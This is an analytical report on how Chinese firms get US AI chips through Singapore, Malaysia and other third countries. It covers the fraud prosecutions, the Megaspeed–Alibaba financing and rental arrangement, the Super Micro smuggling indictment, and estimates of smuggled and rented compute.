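American suspicion of Singapore grew in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones. US officials examined whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe so, and Shanmugam said that no foreign request had prompted the server case. Also in January, US lawmakers named Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China.

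The most cited number against Singapore came from Nvidia's accounts, in which the country made up 22% of third-quarter billings, second only to the United States (Claudia Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Tan See Leng replied in parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. The rest of what Nvidia billed to companies in Singapore went to other countries.

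Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the same argument in November 2026, after BIS named Singapore as a country with a high risk of diversion. He said the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never cross its borders (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*). Wong also said the new license requirement would have some effect on this trade, but that the government could manage it and was more concerned about chips that companies and data centers use in Singapore itself.

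The figures are good evidence against the claim that a fifth of Nvidia's output disappears into Singapore, but much weaker evidence against the claim that some chips pass through the country on their way to China.

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024 was about US$35 billion, so 1% of it would be about US$350 million. Prosecutors estimate the alleged fraud at US$390 million, spread over more than a year. Trade on that scale could therefore fit easily within 1% of Nvidia's revenue, even though that share sounds negligible.

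The figure also covers only Nvidia's own sales. Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life allegedly bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, which had built them with Nvidia chips. Nvidia may have recorded those chips as sales to the server makers' home countries, in which case neither the 22% nor the 1% includes them.

A Singapore company can also help divert chips that never enter the country. If it orders servers for delivery straight to Malaysia and lies about who will use them, Singapore police could still have a fraud to investigate. Figures for chips delivered to Singapore don't measure how many chips Singapore companies help to divert.

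### Help and complaints between Singapore and Washington

Singapore and the US both describe their cooperation as good. Their officials have jointly briefed companies in Singapore on US export rules, and in June 2025 BIS checked goods and documents at Megaspeed, a computing rental company. The Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore first learned of US interest in the company through this visit, four months after its own police began investigating it.

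In its November 12 statement, the ministry also complained that Singapore had received "limited information or assistance" about the supplier, Super Micro. Police in the Megaspeed inquiry needed the company's records to find out whether servers had left Malaysia for somewhere else, contrary to declarations made in Singapore, but Super Micro gave limited cooperation. On July 7, 2025, police and state lawyers asked US officials to help secure that cooperation, and they repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September.

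This is one side's account, but it explains why the two inquiries have gone so differently. Evidence of what a Singapore company told its suppliers, and who it then sold the servers to, can be enough to prove the Aperia charges, although the suppliers' own records would help. The Megaspeed inquiry needed proof of what happened in other countries, where Singapore's police have no powers. Shanmugam had warned in 2025 that no country could deal with such a chain of sales alone.

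The complaint also undermines Washington's case for treating Singapore as a weak point. A week after the ministry's statement, the US license requirement for Singapore took effect, and a few days later BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) notes that the listing followed criticism from US lawmakers and Trump administration officials. The Singapore police had been asking for American evidence of diversion for over a year, and any such evidence would have been useful to them.

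Prime Minister Wong answered questions about this in Canberra on November 24. "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming," he said, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, Straits Times, 2026). He repeated that Singapore does not enforce American controls, but said it did not want companies to use it to get around them. Singapore and the US were therefore working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement".

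The week before, Wong had said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there, and the digital minister, Josephine Teo, had met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology. Such arrangements would let Singapore keep its policy while giving Washington some of the oversight it wants. Inspectors could confirm that servers are in the right building, which would make physical diversion harder. But the 2025 check at Megaspeed was voluntary, and it is not clear what would happen if a company refused to let inspectors in.

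Singapore may have little time to negotiate. By November 27 there were reports that Nvidia had stopped all shipments to the country, though Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said the government had not confirmed them (Lim 2026, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*).

### What a fraud charge can reach

A fraud charge can be effective against smuggling. The penalties are heavy, and the money laundering law extends them to later buyers who never spoke to the supplier. Dell and Super Micro won't knowingly sell to a buyer that plans to send servers to China, so a company that wants to resell them quietly has to lie to someone. The lie usually leaves a written record, such as an end-user form or an email, which a prosecutor can use without following the servers abroad.

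But Singapore can't bring a fraud charge if nobody lies. Suppose a Singapore company buys the 256 servers in the example, tells Dell that it will install them in Johor and rent them to a firm with a Beijing parent, and then does so. Dell might refuse the order, and since November 2026 the sale needs a US license. If Dell sold them without one, it would violate US law, but Singapore would have no fraud to prosecute because nobody deceived Dell. The same is true if the supplier takes part in the scheme.

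The charges against Li come close to this. According to the police, he told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. Super Micro then sold to the company. The alleged crime is that Li's statement was false. It would have been true if the company had kept the servers and rented them out, even to Chinese customers.

The November 2026 rule may widen the reach of Singapore's law without changing it. Suppliers now have a reason to ask how much computing power a data center will supply to Chinese-owned customers, and a false answer could be fraud in the same way as a false claim to be the end user. A Singapore buyer that hides a Chinese tenant would then risk prosecution at home as well as losing its chip supply.

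Even so, suppliers question buyers at the time of sale, and a buyer's tenants can change later. If a buyer takes on a Chinese-owned tenant a year after the sale, the November rule can cover the change, but Singapore's fraud law probably would not, unless the buyer had planned it from the start or gave a false answer when the supplier asked again.

Prosecution is also slow. The first alleged lie dates from November 2023, the first arrests came 15 months later, and prosecutors were still adding defendants 21 months after the arrests. The servers had left Singapore by then, and a conviction would not bring them back. Prosecution can deter other resellers, but US officials cannot rely on it to locate chips that have already been resold.

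In March 2025 Shanmugam thought that Singapore's laws were adequate but hard to enforce across borders, though he did not rule out changing them. That view is reasonable for smuggling but does not apply to rental, where a Chinese customer can openly use chips in a data center abroad and the operator may have told its suppliers the truth.

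## Megaspeed and Alibaba: renting chips to a Chinese company

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia servers, keeps them in Southeast Asian data centers and rents out their computing power. Its largest known customer is a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud company, which advanced much of the money for the servers. US investigators have spent two years examining whether Megaspeed also sent chips to China. In November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary, but it has charged neither with a crime.

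### A gaming spinoff becomes a large chip buyer

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That November a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner the same month, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

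Swiftdata became Megaspeed's owner a month after BIS introduced the headquarters rule, though the timing doesn't prove a motive. Under the rule, Megaspeed's suppliers needed to know whether it had a Chinese parent. Nvidia described Megaspeed as wholly owned by a company outside China with "no China shareholders", as quoted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*. That article reprints part of a May 2026 report by Culper, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall.

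Megaspeed has seven subsidiaries: three in Malaysia and one each in Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States. The seven companies that Washington blacklisted are a slightly different group:

| Company | Listed in | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Owns Megaspeed International |
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | Signs customers and finances the subsidiaries |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Buys most of the servers |
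| MSFusion | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Subsidiary with a server project in Bangkok |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba's subsidiary, a customer and creditor |

"PT" normally marks an Indonesian company, so the third Malaysian entry may really be the Indonesian subsidiary.

According to Liang, Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases at more than 136,000 chips, about 66 times the number in the example data center.

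Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that add up to a much larger figure, $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That total mixes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), and Reuters could not establish which of them went through. So the $4.6 billion in imports is a better guide to what Megaspeed received.

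Megaspeed rents the buildings. Its records include a seven-year, $897 million agreement with the Malaysian company YTL for 96 MW, and smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres and GDS. The 96 MW would equal about a twelfth of Johor's forecast working capacity for 2026.

### How Alibaba's money reached the servers

Alibaba set up Apex in Singapore in July 2023. In January 2024 Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed, which would rent AI computing power to Alibaba. On June 18, 2024, Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes these dates to corporate and customs records that Bloomberg cited.

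In an agreement of the same date, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix gave Apex security, meaning a claim on assets that Apex could enforce if Speedmatrix broke its contract. Accounts differ on what Speedmatrix pledged. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites records that list specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. Bloomberg reported a pledge of Speedmatrix's shares, and the Financial Times reported a pledge of Speedmatrix's entire business. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026.

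Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later. Culper attributes almost all of the growth to $2.9 billion in refundable deposits from an unnamed source, and notes that Megaspeed's subsidiaries owed their parent company the same amount. By March 31, 2025, Apex had prepaid $4.1 billion to its suppliers and owed Alibaba $4.2 billion in loans. Culper stands to gain from the worst interpretation of these figures, but they come from company filings that others can check. A person familiar with the deals also told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies.

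The money therefore seems to have moved from Alibaba to Apex as a loan, from Apex to Megaspeed as a deposit, and from Megaspeed to Speedmatrix, which bought the servers. Speedmatrix imported $4.0 billion of its hardware from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker, according to Culper's reading of trade records. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government put on the Entity List in 2023.

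Two pairs of entries in the records suggest that Speedmatrix bought servers to fill Apex's orders. One Apex agreement covers 2,248 "computing modules", and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips from Aivres. Another Apex agreement, listed at $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second). Speedmatrix ordered 249 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in July 2025, and dividing one number by the other gives:

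44,820 ÷ 249 = 180 petaflops.

That is the speed, on 16-bit numbers, of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 2.5 petaflops each. The 249 systems were almost certainly racks of that kind, since each cost more than $3 million. It is unlikely that both matches are coincidences, but they don't prove that Alibaba used these machines, and the records don't name the end users.

The deposits were also about as large as the cost of the hardware. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's July order cost $3.23 million per system, or $3.78 million with the additional components. If the systems are comparable, Apex's deposits covered 91% to 107% of the purchase price.

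### When a customer starts to look like an owner

On paper, Megaspeed owns the servers and Alibaba rents them. This matters because the headquarters rule covered sales to Apex but not rentals to it. If Megaspeed was only buying on Apex's behalf, prosecutors could argue that Apex was the real buyer and the shipments needed licenses.

A pledge alone is weak evidence of ownership. A mortgage gives a bank a claim on a house, but not ownership or control over who lives there. The person who spoke to Reuters said prepayments are also common in this business, and a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that companies renting out AI chips usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy.

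The size of the deposits is harder to explain as ordinary business. A customer might prepay a few months' rent to reserve capacity, but advancing roughly the full price of the machines amounts to financing their purchase. Apex had separate monthly service agreements worth $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024, so the deposits probably came on top of the rent. They were refundable, and Megaspeed recorded one refund of $50 million. Economically, they resemble a loan secured by the servers.

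Accountants face a similar question with leases. Under the international standard, IFRS 16, a lease is close to a sale if it passes substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership to the customer. Signs of this include a term that covers most of the asset's life and payments that cover nearly all of its value. The Apex agreement runs to March 2028, about three years after the largest deposits. That could be most of an AI chip's commercial life, but many companies use servers for five years or more. Because Megaspeed has to return the deposits, they don't count as payment for the machines the way rent does.

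Four facts would say more about ownership than the pledge does:

- whether Apex chose the hardware
- whether Megaspeed could rent the same servers to someone else
- who could order them moved
- who keeps them after March 2028

The contracts, which are not public, presumably settle some of these points. The evidence so far supports the view that Alibaba financed servers bought to its order, which is very different from an ordinary rental but does not amount to ownership.

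The pledge could also have brought Apex into conflict with the headquarters rule. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken possession of the servers in Malaysia, their in-country transfer to a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a license. If Apex had taken Speedmatrix's shares instead, Speedmatrix would have had a Chinese parent and needed a license for its next chip purchase. Apex could have enforced its claim most easily by having the servers sold to someone else.

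Nvidia's assurance about shareholders did not address any of this, because a company can have no Chinese shareholders and still depend on a Chinese lender. Aivres, Megaspeed's main supplier, poses a related problem. Culper puts the Chinese state's stake in Aivres at a third, below the 50% at which the affiliates rule would restrict it. While that rule is in force, exporters must also investigate minority stakes and are liable even for honest mistakes, as Skadden's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties* (2025) explains. Nvidia says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

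### Smuggling, rental and the law at each date

Public discussion of Megaspeed often merges two allegations. One is that it moved chips to China. The other is that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia but served a Chinese company. They rest on different evidence, and they were not equally unlawful. The table shows when a US license was necessary for chips such as the H100:

| Period | Sending chips to China | Selling chips to Apex in Singapore or Malaysia | Selling chips to an operator without a Chinese parent, which rents them to Apex |
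|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | License | No license | No license |
| Late 2023 to November 18, 2026 | License | License | Generally no license |
| From November 19, 2026 | License | License | License |

All of Megaspeed's known business with Apex before November 19, 2026, falls in the middle period. If Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China during that period without a license, it broke US law. If it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Alibaba, the rental was lawful on the usual reading of the rules, unless Megaspeed was really buying for Apex.

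The word "generally" is needed because BIS warned about military uses in May 2025, and because the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement, though unenforced, was still in the regulations when Speedmatrix ordered the 249 racks in July 2025.

The evidence for rental is strong, and includes corporate filings, contract records and the person close to Alibaba, who described the arrangement as a rental. The public evidence for smuggling is weaker. The records that Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China. Culper, a short seller betting against Nvidia, reports that Bridge Data Centres dropped Megaspeed as a tenant in the spring of 2026. One unnamed source told Culper that Bridge had caught Megaspeed installing "dummy servers" in place of hardware it diverted. That is weak evidence, because it comes from a single anonymous source in a report by a firm with a stake in the outcome, and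 Bridge gave no reason for its decision. Police in Singapore have been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and others made false declarations when buying servers, and US investigators may have unpublished evidence.

Ownership matters much less for future shipments under the November rule, which requires a license whether Alibaba owns, finances or simply rents the servers. At 2.5 petaflops per chip, the 44,820 petaflops in the $1.1 billion agreement come to about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the threshold if all the chips were in one data center. Ownership still matters for past shipments because it could decide whether anyone owes penalties for 2024 and 2025.

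### From a 2024 inquiry to the Entity List

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring of chip sales found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singapore police also visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to the department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) that Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

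Megaspeed still planned to grow after Nvidia's decision. A month later, Speedmatrix placed its $804 million order for the 249 racks with Aivres, not Nvidia. In August 2025 Megaspeed also recorded a proposed $781 million deal for a 100 MW data center, with delivery in 2026. It isn't clear whether Aivres delivered the racks, but the order shows the weakness of a "no sell" list that a chip designer enforces only on its own sales. For the list to work, Nvidia would also have to make the server makers it supplies refuse the same customers.

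On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding the seven companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users. BIS did not claim to have proved any diversion, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, and it did not identify any diverted chips. The specific findings that led to the listing of Apex, which may be the first Alibaba subsidiary to be listed, are also unclear.

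The timing of the listing was partly political. It followed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's public complaint about the delay, and afterwards Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, demanded an explanation for the delay. BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The administration had held off on listing more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Democratic lawmakers are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

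The listing may still have been justified, because a list based on risk is supposed to work before anyone can prove a crime. But by the time BIS acted, Commerce had been investigating for about two years and Megaspeed had bought most of its hardware.

### What the listing changes

The license requirement for the seven companies now covers spare parts, network equipment and software as well as AI chips, and BIS presumes it will deny applications. BIS also advises US companies to treat any transaction with a listed company as a warning sign, which may deter banks and landlords that sell no controlled goods. Malaysia's order to drop the listed firms adds to that pressure.

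Under the listing, Megaspeed can keep running the servers it has until parts fail. But the November rule gives it only until February 17, 2027, to get a license for large existing services to Chinese customers. BIS is unlikely to approve anything for Megaspeed, so its business with Alibaba will probably have to end or shrink a great deal by then.

The listing has little direct effect on Alibaba. It names Apex but not its parent, and the affiliates rule does not extend restrictions to a listed company's owner. Apex also mostly bought computing services rather than goods. But the listing makes Apex's collateral less useful, because taking the pledged servers would now require a license that BIS presumes it will refuse. Alibaba could therefore have trouble recovering its money if Megaspeed can't return the deposits.

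### Denials, and an audit that could test one allegation

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it complies with US export controls and that Huang left in August 2025. It also says that it cooperated with US inspections (CNA, 2026, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*). On November 12, 2026, its chairman and chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, announced that the company had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and take inventory of its chips (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*).

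Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and promised to "seek all legal avenues". It denied the smuggling allegation but did not deny renting chips, which may have been legal under the law as it stood in 2024 and 2025.

Its options in the United States are limited. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments manages the Entity List. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, according to the Federal Register (2024), so one department can keep Apex on the list. The 2018 export control law also shields most BIS decisions from the usual court review of agency action. However, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* reports that BIS removed one Chinese company after it promised stronger compliance measures. Alibaba could also sue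 in China if a supplier or landlord with assets there cut off Apex because of the listing, much as Haiyue Energy sued the subsidiaries of two US banks.

So far no authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules. The lack of charges is little evidence of guilt or innocence, because criminal investigations across several countries are slow. Without charges, the main penalty on the companies rests on an official judgment of risk that no court has examined.

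Megaspeed's inventory could test the smuggling allegation. If the company bought 136,000 chips, the allegation would be hard to sustain if an auditor found them all in data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, but Megaspeed would have to explain where the chips went if tens of thousands were missing. The count would not settle whether the rental was lawful, since Alibaba could have used the chips even if every one is in its rack. It would also need independent checking, because Megaspeed is paying for it. An investigator could compare the serial numbers in the racks with the suppliers' sales records, but Singapore's police say they have struggled to get such records from Super Micro.

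## How many US chips Chinese firms obtain through third countries

On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three people linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. It was the largest chip-smuggling case they had brought, and two of the main estimates of smuggling rely on it.

### The Super Micro indictment

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. It alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro allegedly assembled many of the servers in the United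 States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which sent them on to China without a license. According to Fortune (2026), the servers contained Nvidia H200 and B200 chips.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants ended up in China, so the alleged total is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, but the Justice Department puts a value on the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, gives $150 million for April and May, which conflicts with the department's figure.

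Super Micro's compliance staff audited the places where Company-1 supposedly kept its servers, and the Commerce Department planned its own inspection. Prosecutors say the defendants set out non-working replicas for both because the real servers had already gone to China.

Prosecutors charged each of the three with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiracies to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to those three counts and to obstructing justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to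 Super Micro that might help the defense. Only Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports the new date. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant, the company said in a statement carried in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

In another US prosecution involving a similar route, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them to China through Thailand.

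### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers usually state their results in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. They count a B200 as about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than the ratio of the two chips' TPP.

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for loose cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s across all listings. CNAS then multiplied a range for the number of vendors by a range for each vendor's yearly sales. This gave an estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Sales per vendor are the weakest assumption, because CNAS let them run from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Gray-market sellers may also exaggerate,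 and several may advertise the same stock.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds a simulated 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000. The simulation gave 240,000 for 2025 before the Super Micro indictment, which raised the estimate by 30%, and another indictment could do the same.

The research institute Epoch AI made the most detailed attempt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 320 times the size of the example data center. Epoch AI calculated the number in two ways and combined them, giving more weight to the first:

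- It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, about 282,000 H100e, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody detected. This gave a median of 530,000.
- It multiplied vendors by sales, as CNAS had done, and added chips that users import without a dealer. This gave 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI assumes, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, most likely about 25%. At 25%, a total of 530,000 H100e implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips actually arrived. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, or about 165,000 at 80%. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for most of the published range.

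Two cases make up 89% of the alleged chips. Epoch AI counts up to 141,000 H100e from Super Micro and 111,000 from Megaspeed, though it discounts both in its model. The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference between the 136,000 chips the company had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia cataloged at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and if its planned inventory finds the missing chips in Southeast Asia, they will belong in the count of rented computing instead. Epoch AI also includes about 15,600 H100e from Singapore's server prosecution, although the charges in that case do not depend on any chip reaching China.

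Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on vendors or indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz, finds that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. At the average price in Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. This estimate assumes that smuggling explains the gap, but Malaysia could have recorded some of the same servers as exports to Hong Kong, and some may contain no AI chips.

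Researchers can document far fewer chips individually. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together these amount to perhaps 500 chips, which is a minimum, not an estimate of the total.

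| Source | What it covers | Middle estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Juniewicz, converted at Super Micro prices | Malaysia route, 2024–2025 | 180,000 | None given |

The CNAS figure here is lower than its estimate of 140,000 chips because CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each chip as a full H100 equivalent (H100e).

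The three larger studies agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number, Epoch AI used the CNAS vendor model for half of its own, and both used the Super Micro case. The trade data are more independent and make a total in the low hundreds of thousands credible, but they don't help much in choosing between 300,000 and a million.

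### Rented computing

Rented chips stay abroad, so none of these estimates include them. ChinaTalk's separate estimate is that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e in foreign data centers, which would make rental their largest source of computing:

| Source of Chinese computing | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
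| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The ranges for rented and Chinese-made chips overlap, so their ranking could be reversed. ChinaTalk listed the overseas clusters mentioned in press reports and tender documents, estimated a size range for each, and multiplied the sum to account for undiscovered clusters, which is the weakest step. A ChinaTalk companion article started from the computing power that China's models would need and also reached 2.8 million, although its author warned that both totals could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

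*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up reported Chinese rentals. The upper figure is all the computing that companies worldwide offer for rent, minus what the leading US labs use. Chinese customers could not have rented all of it, and King thinks the real number is probably near the lower figure.

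Southeast Asia accounts for the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate, and the biggest uncertainty in it is a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were also going into data centers in Malaysia for ByteDance to use, at a cost of over $2.5 billion. The Carnegie Endowment describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Together the two deals come to nearly 130,000 H100e, about an eighth of ChinaTalk's median. The rest depends on clusters whose size is not public.

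Rentals like these were generally legal until November 2026, and many run for five to seven years. They are far above the new US threshold of 12 million TPP per data center. If ByteDance's chips are B200s in one location, they supply about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold. Tencent's would supply 45 times the threshold. An operator would have to split 36,000 B200s among more than 100 unlinked data centers to avoid needing a license.

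Chinese companies can probably use this computing for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and Southeast Asia. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but they sit in the same building, and the engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and occasionally collect results. The training data can be flown in on hard drives, as one developer did in Malaysia in 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

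### How much Chinese labs depend on these chips

Chinese labs rarely disclose that they trained a model on restricted chips, but the model itself can contain evidence. A model starts as random numbers whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and training does not entirely erase that pattern. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* checked published models for it. Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. The method's results were correct for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware.

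This is strong evidence that the four companies had access to Blackwell chips, but it doesn't show where the chips were. A chip in Johor leaves the same pattern as one smuggled into Shenzhen. The method identifies only the chip that created the starting numbers, and the company could have done the rest of the training on others. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu still matched Hopper, so not every large Chinese developer had switched to Blackwell.

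Unemployment Labs estimates that each of the Blackwell models needed between 500 and 3,000 chips for two to three months. Even 3,000 Blackwells are about 7,500 H100e, less than 1% of what ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent. A final training run uses a small part of a lab's computing, and the rest presumably goes to experiments and answering users. A lab that lost its rented chips could therefore still finish a model, but it would have fewer chips for experiments beforehand and for serving users afterward. Each of the five training runs would need a license under the November rule if it took place in a single data center abroad, because 334 B200s are enough to pass the threshold.

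Losing rented chips could also slow a lab's releases. Unemployment Labs dates Moonshot's Kimi K2 to July 2025, K2.5 to January 2026 and K3 to July 2026, six months apart. If, hypothetically, half of Moonshot's computing came from rented chips abroad and the time between releases depended only on computing power, losing those chips would double the wait to a year. In practice, a lab could probably shorten the delay by running fewer experiments.

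Chinese chips are unlikely to replace rented ones soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and says the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, by a writer who toured Chinese labs in the spring of 2026, says a shortage of computing power is constraining the whole industry.

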